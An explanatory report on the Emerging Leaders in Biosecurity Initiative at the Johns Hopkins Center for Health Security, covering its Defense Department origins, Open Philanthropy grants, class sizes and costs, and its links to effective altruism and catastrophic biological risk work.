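# The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative: its funding from Open Philanthropy and its ties to effective altruism

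## What is the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, and how did it begin?

The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI) is a one-year fellowship for people who work, or want to work, in biosecurity, the effort to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous disease outbreaks, especially deliberate or accidental ones. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank in Baltimore, runs the program, and each class has 25 to 31 fellows. Fellows keep their jobs or studies and meet several times during the year for workshops, site visits and conversations with senior officials and scientists. The US Department of Defense paid for the first four classes, between 2012 and 2016. Since then, the main known funder has been Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

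### The organisations and the terms

D. A. Henderson, the physician who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded the Center at Johns Hopkins University in 1998, fourteen years before the fellowship began. Its purpose was to study how a country could protect its civilians from biological attack. The Center later moved to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), so the early documents on ELBI use the name UPMC Center for Health Security. It returned to Johns Hopkins around the start of 2017. Tom Inglesby, also a physician, headed the Center when ELBI began and directed the fellowship as well.

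Open Philanthropy gives away money that comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out through evidence and argument where money and careers do the most good, and to act on the result. Some effective altruists prioritize malaria or the treatment of farm animals. Others have concluded that rare global disasters deserve far more attention than they get, and pandemics are among their main concerns.

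That last group is particularly interested in global catastrophic biological risk, the risk of a biological event so severe that governments and other institutions could not contain the worldwide damage. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave severe pandemics as its example in a 2026 call for scholarship applications. An event of any origin would qualify if it were bad enough, including a natural pandemic, a laboratory escape or an attack with an engineered virus. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, were too limited to meet the definition. Much ordinary biosecurity work, such as laboratory inspection or hospital infection control, also deals with events well below this threshold.

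ELBI is a form of field-building, which means spending to enlarge or strengthen a profession through training, networks and career support. ELBI itself does no research and makes no policy.

### Founding with Defense Department money

ELBI began in 2012 with money from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Department of Defense that counters weapons of mass destruction. Its work includes helping partner countries secure their laboratories and spot outbreaks early, so the agency had a continuing need for people who understood both biology and security policy. When the UPMC Center for Health Security (2016) announced ELBI's fourth class, Inglesby credited "the vision and support of the Department of Defense" and named the agency.

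Andrew Weber was assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs when the fellowship started. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that came out of effective altruism, names him as one of the fellowship's founders. In his welcome to the UPMC Center for Health Security's *Class of 2014 Yearbook* (2014), Weber himself wrote only that "we supported the creation of the ELBI fellowship". He said the aim was to bring fresh ideas and new perspectives into policymaking. Inglesby used "we founded", with "we" meaning the Center. Both accounts could be true if the Defense Department supplied the money and some of the impetus while the Center designed and ran the programme, but neither man explained who first had the idea. Weber also met the 2014 fellows privately at the Pentagon in March of that year and talked with them again in Atlanta in September.

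The UPMC Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative Class of 2015 Yearbook* (Inglesby and two colleagues, 2015) lists the benefits the department expected from its funding, which were a stronger biosecurity workforce of its own, contacts with outside experts, and new connections with allied countries. These aims concern staffing and alliances, and they do not require any view about how likely a civilisation-threatening pandemic is. The department also stayed closely involved in the programme. Agency staff sat on the steering committee ex officio, and a contractor, CENTRA Technology, handled tasks such as note-taking, videography and conference reports.

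During the Defense years, the fellowship held two workshops a year, one in spring and one in autumn, with online seminars and a writing competition in between. The class of 2014 started in March at the White House, where staff briefed the fellows on research that could do harm in the wrong hands and on the Global Health Security Agenda, a newly announced international effort to improve countries' defences against outbreaks. The fellows spent the next day with speakers from government, intelligence and industry, then toured the biodefence laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and finished at the Pentagon. In September they went to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa was then growing, and the workshop also covered recent laboratory accidents and the discovery of forgotten smallpox virus in storage at the National Institutes of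 Health. Five winners of the writing competition presented their papers.

The Washington half of the year changed little after that, but the location of the autumn workshop did change. In 2015 fellows went abroad for the first time, visiting two British sites, the defence laboratory at Porton Down and the Pirbright Institute, which researches animal diseases. The class of 2016 went to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Stanford University in California, where more of the programme covered biotechnology. That class was the last funded by the Defense Department. The UPMC Center for Health Security's *Class of 2016 Yearbook* (2016) still thanked the agency for its "visionary leadership and support", though the UPMC Center for Health Security (2016) had announced in October 2016 that Open Philanthropy would pay for the next three years.

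### How a fellowship year works

In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative Class of 2017 Yearbook* (2017), Inglesby and his deputy, Anita Cicero, credited Open Philanthropy's new funding with adding events, increasing contact among fellows and giving them more exposure to senior people. The main addition in 2017 was a research symposium in July, where fellows and alumni presented their work to one another. By 2018 this format was established.

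Recruitment for the initiative began in late 2017. The University of Guelph in Canada passed the call on to its researchers in a notice titled *John Hopkins Centre*. Applicants needed either one year of professional experience in a relevant field or a master's or doctoral program that they were enrolled in or had completed within the past three years. The Center told them to continue their main jobs or studies, attend the sponsored events, and submit a paper for the writing competition. It paid for travel, meals and lodging for the two workshops and the symposium. A typical class of 28 had 24 US citizens, two British citizens and two Canadians.

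Applications closed on 22 December 2017. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security named the 28 fellows on 6 February 2018, according to its *Class of 2018 Yearbook* (2018).

- **6 to 8 March, Washington.** Staff of the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy briefed the fellows at the White House. A day of expert presentations followed, then a visit to the Department of Health and Human Services. The dinner speaker was Jason Matheny, director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.
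- **25 and 26 July, Washington.** At the second annual symposium, fellows and alumni shared research and professional experience, and Inglesby led a discussion of what the next generation of biosecurity systems might look like.
- **24 to 27 September, Oxford.** The fellows stayed at St Hugh's College and heard talks on biosecurity strategy, the response to deliberate attacks, and pathogens with pandemic potential. They toured Oxford Nanopore Technologies, a maker of DNA-sequencing devices, and took up the World Health Organization's role in health security. The workshop ended with Viral Storm, a tabletop exercise, in which participants sit together and talk their way through an imaginary emergency.
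- **3 to 6 December, Geneva.** Six alumni, from the 2018 class and earlier ones, won places on a delegation to the annual meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. They attended the proceedings and side events and joined a forum on scientific advances that the Center sponsored.

Alumni in the Washington area also met twice for drinks with a guest speaker. An ordinary fellow's scheduled events took nine days in total, not counting Geneva, travel or any writing. That leaves little time to teach virology or arms control, and most fellows already have a profession when they join. The programme mainly offers them the chance to meet people, including one another, and continued access afterwards. Alumni can return for the symposium, apply for Geneva, mentor later fellows and attend the Center's other events.

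The fellowship still runs three multi-day workshops a year, but its entry rules have changed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security now asks for a completed master's or doctoral degree, current enrolment in a doctoral programme, or at least three years of professional experience, according to its application page, *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship*. Being enrolled in a master's programme is no longer enough, and the minimum experience has risen from one year to three, so the fellowship is now aimed at people slightly further into their careers.

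Applicants send a personal statement of up to 500 words, an essay of up to 1,000 words on a technical or policy problem in biosecurity, a CV, two letters of recommendation and a video of up to two minutes. They may use AI to tidy their grammar, but the Center rejects anyone who uses it to write most of the essay or statement. Reviewers judge the written work, accomplishments and letters, and try to balance each class by geography, technical background and experience.

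### Class sizes, applicants and acceptance rates

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made its largest change to eligibility with the class of 2022, when it opened the program to applicants from nearly all countries. Today it excludes only countries under US embargo or sanctions. The Center publishes its selection figures in a yearly notice that has had the same title since at least 2018. *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2018) reported more than 120 applicants. The later figures below come from the notices of May 2022, January 2023, December 2023, January 2025 and December 2025. Where the Center gave only a minimum number of applicants, the acceptance rate is a maximum.

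| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Year of the programme, as the Center numbers it | Class number, by direct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 28 | more than 120 | at most 23% | sixth | 6 |
| 2022 | 30 | 228 | 13% | eighth | 8 |
| 2023 | 31 | more than 227 | at most 14% | tenth | 9 |
| 2024 | 30 | about 350 | about 9% | eleventh | 10 |
| 2025 | 31 | more than 300 | at most 10% | twelfth | 11 |
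| 2026 | 25 | more than 270 | at most 9% | thirteenth | 12 |

Places have therefore become harder to get, though not steadily. The applicant pool roughly doubled between 2018 and 2022, peaked for the class of 2024 and has since shrunk by perhaps a fifth. The acceptance rate for 2026 is low partly because the Center took only 25 people. The makeup of the pool also changed, so the fall in the acceptance rate from 23% to 9% does not simply reflect higher standards. Applicants in 2018 came mostly from three countries, while later ones came from most of the world, and the Covid-19 pandemic had made biosecurity a far more familiar career. These totals do not show how an American applicant's chances have changed.

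The last two columns of the table disagree from 2023 onwards, and the reason is unclear. The alumni lists in the 2018 yearbook show 25 fellows in 2012, none in 2013, and 28 in each class from 2014 to 2017. The 2018 class also had 28. CCDD, a Harvard research centre on communicable disease, put the 2019 class at 30 when it congratulated one of its students on her place. That makes 195 fellows in seven classes. In May 2022 the Center spoke of "more than 195 alumni" and called 2022 the eighth year. Both figures fit if it ran no class in 2020 or 2021, when its staff were dealing with the COVID-19 pandemic.

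Eight months later, however, the Center was in its "tenth year". An unlisted class of about 30 in 2020 or 2021 would explain the later numbering and most of the later alumni totals, but it would contradict the 2022 figures. An uncorrected counting error seems at least as likely. ELBI has had twelve documented classes, with 342 fellows including those of 2026.

The Center set the application period for the 2027 class as 15 August to 30 September 2026 and promised to select and announce the fellows by the end of December. It does not appear to have announced them by 5 December, which is consistent with past years, when it named the classes of 2024 and 2026 in the third week of December and those of 2023 and 2025 in January.

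## How much has Open Philanthropy given, and why?

Open Philanthropy published nine grants to the Center between October 2016 and June 2024, worth about $55.3 million in total. Only the first, for $2,744,000, went entirely to ELBI. According to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, the funder has given more than $260 million to biosecurity in over 140 grants, so the Center has received about a fifth of that.

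Formally, Open Philanthropy recommends a grant and another body pays it, usually Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures keeps its own list of grants, and its amounts sometimes differ from Open Philanthropy's because a few grants grew after the award. For the September 2019 grant, Good Ventures' *CHS* lists $19,500,000, Good Ventures' *Center for Health Security* lists $19,862,755, and Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* lists $20,192,755, with a note that the amount changed in July 2022. Open Philanthropy did not explain the increase. The table uses the highest and latest figure.

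| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose | Part for ELBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | $2,744,000 | three years | ELBI, including work with its alumni | all |
| January 2017 | $16,000,000 | three years | general operating support, health security work, and an initiative on global catastrophic biological risks | no mention of ELBI |
| June 2018 | $127,600 | one conference | biosecurity fellowship and panel at SynBioBeta, a synthetic biology conference | none |
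| September 2019 | $20,192,755 | three years | policy research, communications, advocacy and ELBI | unknown |
| February 2020 | $1,860,000 | up to four years | master's and PhD programme | none |
| September 2022 | $3,908,161 | three years | doctoral programme and scholarships | none |
| March 2023 | $10,000,000 | three years | biosecurity work and reducing catastrophic risks from pandemics | no mention of ELBI |
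| May 2023 | $381,220 | unknown | Health Security Scholars | none |
| June 2024 | $86,981 | unknown | Health Security Scholars | none |

ELBI had its own grant until 2019, when Open Philanthropy included it in the Center's general funding without specifying a separate amount. Open Philanthropy did not mention the fellowship in its short description of the $10 million grant of 2023, but the Center credited Open Philanthropy in its class announcements up to December 2025. The Center probably paid for the recent classes out of the 2023 grant, though neither organisation has confirmed this.

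The smaller grants supported other routes into the same profession. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* lists $169,600 for the 2018 SynBioBeta meeting, of which $127,600 went to the Center and $42,000 to the conference organiser. For the degree programme that began in 2020, Open Philanthropy paid for four PhD students for four years each and four master's students for one year each, as well as faculty time and a junior administrator. The renewal in Good Ventures' *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* covered PhD scholarships and some final projects by Doctor of Public Health (DrPH) students. Open Philanthropy also made two grants for Health Security Scholars, which it said pays early-career professionals to work on health security policy. The second grant was less than a quarter the size of the first.

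### Why Open Philanthropy took over the fellowship

The immediate reason was that ELBI was losing its original funder, the Department of Defense. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, its page for the October 2016 grant, that the department did not plan to renew its support that year. Open Philanthropy understood that the decision was unrelated to the programme's quality and that any later defence money was uncertain. It did not claim that ELBI would otherwise have closed, and it is unknown whether another funder would have stepped in.

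Open Philanthropy also wanted such a programme because it thought biosecurity lacked a pipeline of future leaders, and it expected the small number of experts to be a "rate-limiting factor" in its own efforts to expand the field. A grantmaker can increase its budget in a year, but it takes longer to produce experienced virologists who also understand treaties, or lawyers who also understand laboratories. If too few people can do the work, extra money mostly moves the same people between projects. The fellowship was meant to help trained people from neighbouring fields enter biosecurity and to develop those who had recently joined.

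The second argument was that people working on hospital preparedness, disease surveillance, arms control and vaccine development may have little contact with one another, although a serious outbreak would involve all of them. Open Philanthropy believed that many of the field's hard problems needed cooperation across these specialisms. It hoped that fellows would learn about other specialisms and make friends in them.

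Open Philanthropy also expected the fellowship to help the US government make better decisions. In the short run, fellows could bring new ideas to agency staff. In the long run, it hoped some fellows would take senior government posts, with technical knowledge and contacts across the field.

These reasons overlap heavily with the Defense Department's, though the department also wanted ties with allied countries. The 2016 reasoning did not rely on the special importance of global catastrophic biological risks, so a funder worried mainly about ordinary epidemics could have made the same case.

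The arguments were plausible, but Open Philanthropy offered little evidence that ELBI was achieving these aims. ELBI had been running since 2012, so Open Philanthropy could have compared earlier fellows' careers before and after the fellowship, or asked their employers about them, but it published no such evidence. It based its favourable opinion on the programme's reputation, its own high regard for the Center and the judgement of its biosecurity programme officer, Jaime Yassif, a former fellow. The Center's staff also reviewed the grant page before publication, which is a sensible way to catch factual errors but makes the page a less independent assessment.

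The money let the fellowship continue and expand. The UPMC Center for Health Security (2016) said the funding would give fellows access to more events in the United States and abroad and provide a structure for the alumni network. Inglesby thanked the new funder for its "vision and support", the same words he had used about the Defense Department.

### The cost of a place

The 2016 grant came to about $915,000 a year, or at most $32,700 for each of the 28 fellows planned a year. The three classes of 2017 to 2019 had 86 fellows in total, two more than planned, which lowers the figure to $31,900. Both figures are upper limits on the cost of training a fellow, because the grant also paid for work with alumni. Money from other sources would raise the true cost, but the Center credited no other funder of ELBI in those years.

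This is a lot for a part-time programme. An ordinary fellow in 2018 had nine days of scheduled events, so the grant came to as much as $3,600 per fellow per day. Besides the fellows' travel and lodging, much of the money presumably went to the staff who selected them, arranged the meetings and maintained the alumni network. Open Philanthropy did not publish a budget for the grant, so the split between staff and travel is unknown.

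The Center's degree programme provides a rough comparison. The 2020 grant paid for 20 student-years at an average of $93,000 each, including faculty and administrative costs. A year of full-time graduate study therefore cost about three times as much as a place on ELBI. The degree programme offered far more teaching and research, while ELBI reached many more people and let them keep their jobs. Whether ELBI was the better purchase depends mainly on how valuable the introductions and later contacts are to fellows who already have careers.

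At the same $915,000 a year, eight ELBI classes would have cost roughly $7.3 million, or about 13% of the $55.3 million given since 2016. The real cost could be higher, since the fellowship now takes people from most of the world and prices have risen. But Open Philanthropy could have paid less, because a second funder helped with at least one class.

### The $16 million grant of 2017

In January 2017, three months after taking on ELBI, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant to the organisation that runs it, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The grant was the funder's biggest in biosecurity up to that time, and Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains it in unusual detail. Open Philanthropy thought that almost nobody was working explicitly on global catastrophic biological risks and that little biosecurity policy research or advocacy was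 independent. It considered the Center the leading US think tank in the field and the best place to address both gaps.

Most of the money was general operating support, which the Center could spend as it saw fit. There was no fixed budget, but Open Philanthropy expected the Center to use each year's money roughly as follows.

- **About $1.5 million for existing staff time.** The Center could then stop taking on projects that it considered less important but needed for the income.
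- **Between $1 million and $1.3 million for new staff.** The likely posts included senior associates, mid-level analysts, a communications director, a grants manager and someone for the website and graphic design.
- **Between $1.2 million and $1.5 million for the direct costs of projects.**
- **About $1.3 million to replace part of the unrestricted money from UPMC.** The Center had lost this support when it moved to Johns Hopkins.

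These lines add up to between $5 million and $5.6 million, which fits a grant of $5.3 million a year. Open Philanthropy estimated that the Center's annual budget would rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million. About half of the yearly grant paid for this increase, and the rest replaced existing income, either from UPMC or from projects that the Center intended to drop.

The Center planned to spend about one third of its total funding and staff time on catastrophic risks, or roughly $2.7 million a year under its projected budget, and the rest on general health security and public health preparedness. Open Philanthropy accepted this split because the same systems serve both purposes. A country needs to spot outbreaks, distribute medicines and mobilise medical teams in both modest and catastrophic epidemics, and stopping a modest epidemic may prevent a catastrophic one.

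Open Philanthropy also described several ways the grant could disappoint. The Center gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did, so it might choose different projects. Open Philanthropy was not especially worried about this because it planned to discuss projects with the Center throughout the grant. Some work on catastrophic risks could also cause controversy, and any organisation that grows by half in a short time may run into trouble.

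Open Philanthropy was most uncertain about the Center's results. It thought the Center had strongly influenced policy in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but saw less clear evidence of this in more recent years. It blamed tight funding, dependence on government contracts and declining official interest in biosecurity. A grant could ease the first two problems but do little about the third. The explanation may be right, but Open Philanthropy had not exhaustively reviewed the Center's policy record, and an organisation can also lose influence for reasons that more money will not fix.

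Both sides were more emphatic in their public announcement, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017). Inglesby expected a "transformative impact" on the Center's work. Cicero called the two organisations' goals a great match, and Yassif also described them as well aligned. The announcement did not mention the difference in priorities that Open Philanthropy had acknowledged on its own page.

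### Did the money make the Center more independent?

Open Philanthropy argued that the Center's heavy reliance on government money limited its independence. Senior staff had to spend time winning and managing contracts, and the Center could not always choose its own projects or respond quickly to new problems. Open Philanthropy expected the Center to make "more candid policy recommendations" if it relied less on government money. The concern is reasonable, since the Center advises the agencies that fund it.

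One objection is that the Center was replacing one dominant funder with another. The 2017 grant alone would provide two thirds of the Center's projected $8 million budget. With the ELBI grant, Open Philanthropy's share would be between 70% and 78%, depending on whether the projection already included the fellowship. If the old budget of $5.3 million included the $1.3 million or more that UPMC supplied each year, government could have provided at most about three quarters of that budget. Measured by share of budget, the Center therefore became roughly as dependent on Open Philanthropy as it could have been on government.

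But the kind of dependence changed. A government contract usually pays for a particular piece of work, while most of the 2017 grant came without assigned projects. The Center's recommendations were also not aimed mainly at Open Philanthropy. A scholar who wanted to criticise a federal agency's pandemic preparations would have less to fear if someone else paid their salary.

The Center would have had more to lose by disagreeing with Open Philanthropy itself, for example by arguing that catastrophic risks receive too much attention compared with common infections. Open Philanthropy had its own view on that question, expected to keep advising on projects, and would decide whether to renew the grant. This doesn't mean that it told the Center what to conclude, but even with greater freedom from government, the Center could still face pressure from a funder. Open Philanthropy did not list the Center's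 dependence on it among the risks.

A single federal project led from the Center has since become worth more per year than Open Philanthropy's main grant. Open Philanthropy's main support rose to $6.7 million a year under the 2019 grant, then fell to $3.3 million under the 2023 one. In September 2023 the CDC awarded $23.5 million over five years, or $4.7 million a year, to a project on outbreak analysis and disease modelling. Maryland Matters' *Johns Hopkins to receive $23.5M as part of new nationwide disease response* names the university as the recipient and Caitlin Rivers, a senior scholar at the Center, as the project's leader. PMLive's *CDC awards over $23m to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security project* names the Center as the recipient. Some of the money may go to partners.

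More federal money followed in 2024, when the CDC chose Johns Hopkins as one of ten regional centres for public health preparedness. The ten institutions shared about $9.1 million in the first year, an average of roughly $900,000 each, according to the Center for Health Security's *The Johns Hopkins University selected as Regional Center for Public Health Preparedness*. Crystal Watson, a senior scholar who also helped manage ELBI, was one of the project's leaders.

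Private support has broadened too. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grantmaker, advised an outside donor to give the Center $1,076,000 in general support in November 2024, according to a copy of its grant page in Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also lists the Center among organisations supported by entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth.

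The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Who We Are* lists Coefficient Giving first among 19 funders. The others include the World Health Organization, the Gates and Rockefeller foundations, the CDC and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The list has no dates or amounts, so some of these may be past supporters. The objection was strong in 2017 but is now weaker for the Center as a whole. But large federal projects have returned, so Open Philanthropy's hope of reducing reliance on government has been only partly fulfilled, if at all.

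ELBI has remained much more dependent on one funder than the Center as a whole. The Center may have many supporters, but it has credited very few with paying for the fellowship. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, the Center could perhaps keep ELBI going with other unrestricted money, but it could not simply transfer funds the CDC awarded for disease modelling.

### Effective Giving and the money since 2023

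The one known exception is Effective Giving, which advises wealthy donors. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security named it alongside Open Philanthropy as a supporter of the class of 2024. The Center did not say how much Effective Giving gave or whether the money was its own or came from a donor it advised. One of that year's 30 fellows listed Effective Giving as an affiliation. This shows that the funder and the fellowship had overlapping networks, but there is no evidence that the support affected her selection. When the Center announced the next class in January 2025, it credited only Open Philanthropy.

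Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In a press release that day, it explained that it had begun by working mainly with one philanthropic partner, Good Ventures, and now advised several major donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It had directed more than $4 billion since 2014. The change had no visible effect on ELBI. A month later, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security still thanked the "Open Philanthropy Project" for supporting the class of 2026, a form of the name that the funder had used in its grant pages from 2016 to 2019.

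It is less clear who will fund the fellowship in future. The $10 million grant of March 2023 was for three years, so its planned term ended around March 2026, near the start of the 2026 class's year. No later general grant to the Center appears to be public. The ten most recent awards in Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* date from September 2024 to March 2025. None went to the Center, but the list is too old to rule out a renewal in 2026.

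In autumn 2026, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security invited DrPH students working on catastrophic biological risks to apply for scholarships funded by Coefficient Giving. At most two students would receive $10,000 each in 2027. This is weak evidence of a new grant, because such a small sum could easily be left over from an earlier one. The Center also recruited an ELBI class for 2027, but *Apply to the ELBI Fellowship* does not name a funder. The money for that class may come from an unpublished renewal, unspent funds from 2023, or another source.

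## How closely is ELBI tied to effective altruism and to work on catastrophic biological risks?

ELBI has relied on funding from Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, since 2016, and effective altruist websites have publicised it. However, most of its fellows come from outside effective altruism, and applicants do not have to share Open Philanthropy's priorities.

### The Center's work on catastrophic biological risks

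The Center does not appear to have published figures showing whether it spent a third of its money and staff time on catastrophic biological risks, as it had planned in 2017. But it started writing about the subject within months of the $16 million grant.

The Center's staff began by publishing a working definition in its journal, *Health Security*. Schoch-Spana, Cicero and Adalja reviewed the 1918 influenza pandemic, the milder 2009 pandemic and the H5N1 bird flu in *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2017). They also considered how a worse event could damage governments, international relations and social stability.

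Their definition requires a loss of control but no minimum number of deaths, which leaves room for disagreement. Covid-19 killed around 15 million people in 2020 and 2021, by estimates of excess deaths, and governments failed to contain it. Yet *For the Good of the Globe*, an ethics article that uses the Center's definition, treats Covid-19 as minor compared with possible future biological catastrophes. *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, by Palmer, Tiu and colleagues, notes that some scholars think epidemics are the only global catastrophes in history, while others deny that any epidemic has qualified. Megan Palmer, the lead author, had been an ELBI fellow in 2016.

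Open Philanthropy used the term for more extreme risks. In *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, its programme officer Claire Zabel (2018) told an effective altruism conference that the term meant risks that could derail or destroy human civilisation in the long term. She said her team worked on biosecurity mainly to make the long-term future go well, and less to help people now.

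The argument for this priority rests on expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, so even a tiny reduction in its probability may be worth a lot. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, lowering its probability by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) roughly estimates the risk of extinction from advanced bioweapons and compares the cost of reducing it with that of existing biosecurity work. It finds that work on extinction risk could be the better use of money even under conservative assumptions. This conclusion depends on giving substantial weight to people who do not yet exist and on estimating the probability of something that has never happened.

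The Center's definition doesn't depend on either assumption. A government that cares only about its present citizens still has good reason to fear an epidemic that nobody can control.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security went on to study how to persuade others to take catastrophic biological risks seriously. *Risk communication strategies for the very worst of cases*, its report based on research from 2017 and 2018, described concern about these risks as limited to a "discrete set of scientists and organizations", mostly in Europe and the United States. The Center looked for lessons in earlier campaigns about nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change, then recommended ways to raise awareness and motivate action. It was now trying to win support for work on these risks as well as defining them.

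The definition was also used outside the Center's research. The GHS Index, which measures how well countries can prevent and respond to epidemics, refers readers to the 2017 essay to explain how its measures relate to catastrophic risks. The Center helped create the index with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit in Washington that had received money from Open Philanthropy for the project.

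The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security does not work only on catastrophic risks, however. Its *Opportunities and Risks in the Life Sciences* includes projects on policy options for gene synthesis, funded by Open Philanthropy, and on international guidelines for biosecurity ethics, funded by the State Department. Gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, matters for catastrophic risk because it could help someone build a dangerous virus, but it also matters for much more limited attacks.

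Inglesby told 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, that he did not expect a lasting profession devoted only to catastrophic biological risks (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *The careers and policies that can prevent global catastrophic biological risks*). He argued that anyone who wants to understand the worst epidemics must first understand ordinary ones, and that both require hospitals, vaccines, medicines and diagnosis. He wanted more people who care about catastrophic events to join biosecurity, but he wanted to "bring them into the larger field as opposed to creating a separate field". He also said that no part of the US government had clear responsibility for preparing for extraordinarily large events, so outsiders had to make the case for that work.

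In ELBI, a fellow who studies human extinction spends the year with hospital planners, army scientists and public health lawyers, and they may influence one another.

### How much of this reaches the fellowship?

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security does not mention catastrophic risk when it describes ELBI's aims. For the class of 2027, the center let applicants write their essay on any current biosecurity issue, and its published selection criteria include no preference for a particular kind of risk.

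The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security requires students to include at least one component on global catastrophic biological risks in their research to qualify for the doctoral scholarships that Coefficient Giving funds. It could easily have asked ELBI applicants for an essay on the same subject, so it probably chose not to.

Zabel described a separate Open Philanthropy programme that paid for graduate study and internships. It was intended for people who were "relatively value aligned" with the funder's view of biosecurity and particularly interested in catastrophic risks. The programme had accepted six applicants by the time of her talk. ELBI had 28 fellows that year and did not apply a comparable test.

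Some of the 2018 workshop topics, such as pathogens with pandemic potential, are relevant to catastrophic risk. But the Defense Department had also wanted fellows to learn about attacks and dangerous research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security opened its 2018 yearbook with a passage from the US National Biodefense Strategy about incidents that could cost "thousands of American lives". That is the language of national security, and a toll in the thousands is far below the threshold of a global catastrophe. This evidence about the programme's content stops in 2018, so the workshops may have changed since.

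Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, feared that Open Philanthropy would have a much stronger effect on the field as a whole. She thought global catastrophes were among the least likely biological risks. She argued that Open Philanthropy was drawing experienced researchers towards this narrow problem, and that heavy spending on it "may irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking".

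Effective altruists debated her article in *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?*. One commenter, a professional adviser to philanthropists, objected that she treated the amount of research as fixed and could instead have asked Open Philanthropy to fund other biosecurity work as well. The person who started the discussion had spoken privately with researchers and thought the money had indeed redirected some established scholars. Those researchers considered catastrophic risks a valid concern, but not important enough to crowd out everything else.

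Lentzos's worry is reasonable for research grants, because a scholar who needs money has a reason to choose a subject the main funder likes. It applies less directly to ELBI, because fellows keep their jobs and the Center does not pay them to study anything. The fellowship's speakers could still influence them, and so could knowing that a large funder cares about one part of the field.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security does not present itself as part of effective altruism. It calls itself a network of scholars who do "independent research" on how science and technology can strengthen health security. Effective altruists have shown a more visible interest in the Center. 80,000 Hours mentioned ELBI when it introduced the interview with Inglesby. The Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, has a page on the Center that notes its grants from Open Philanthropy.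 According to the same page, Founders Pledge named the Center as one of four recommended organisations in a report on safeguarding the long-term future. Such recommendations probably bring ELBI some applicants, but they are only weak evidence of the Center's own view of effective altruism.

### Two former fellows at Open Philanthropy

The most sensitive ties concern two alumni who later worked for Open Philanthropy. One of them, Jaime Yassif, was in the first ELBI class, in 2012, and was later the programme officer whose opinion helped justify the 2016 grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed that she was an alumna in the last sentence of the grant page.

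For the $16 million grant three months later, Open Philanthropy based its view of the whole Center "in large part" on Yassif's positive opinion, together with its own review of organisations in the field. She had talked with the Center's leaders several times, read material they supplied and asked other experts about its work. The page for this grant did not mention her fellowship, possibly because ELBI was not among the grant's stated purposes.

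Andrew Snyder-Beattie was a fellow in 2018, while he was director of research at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied threats to human survival until it closed in 2024. His biography in the yearbook described his work as the "protection of future generations", so the Center knew of this interest. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant paid for his class. In September 2019, a year after the class's final workshop, Open Philanthropy named him as the investigator of the $20.2 million grant that renewed its support for both the Center and ELBI. Open Philanthropy did not mention on the grant page that he had been a fellow, but the omission concealed little because the Center had published his name and biography.

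The conflict-of-interest worry is that people may feel grateful to a programme that helped them and friendly towards those who run it. They may also misjudge how well it works. A fellow who becomes a grantmaker at a major foundation has had an unusually successful career, and may give the fellowship too much credit or assume that other fellows gained as much. This worry applies even if neither Yassif nor Snyder-Beattie made money from the decision, and nobody has suggested that the Center paid either of them.

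The usual reply is that such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. By September 2019 the Center had admitted 195 people to ELBI, chosen because they seemed likely to become leaders. A funder that refused to hire any of them, or kept them away from every grant to the Center, would lose some of the people best able to judge the Center. Former fellows also know things an outsider would struggle to find out, such as whether the meetings were useful and whether the contacts lasted.

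This explains how the overlap arose, but not why Open Philanthropy disclosed it in 2016 and left it out in 2019, when one sentence would have been enough. Open Philanthropy could also have asked someone without ties to the Center to assess ELBI separately, or collected evidence on what happened to fellows in general. It may have done so internally, but its pages do not mention it. There is no evidence that either person's history changed a decision, and Open Philanthropy admired the Center's research for other reasons. Leaving out the connection in 2019 was still a lapse, because the grant was large and the connection was recent.

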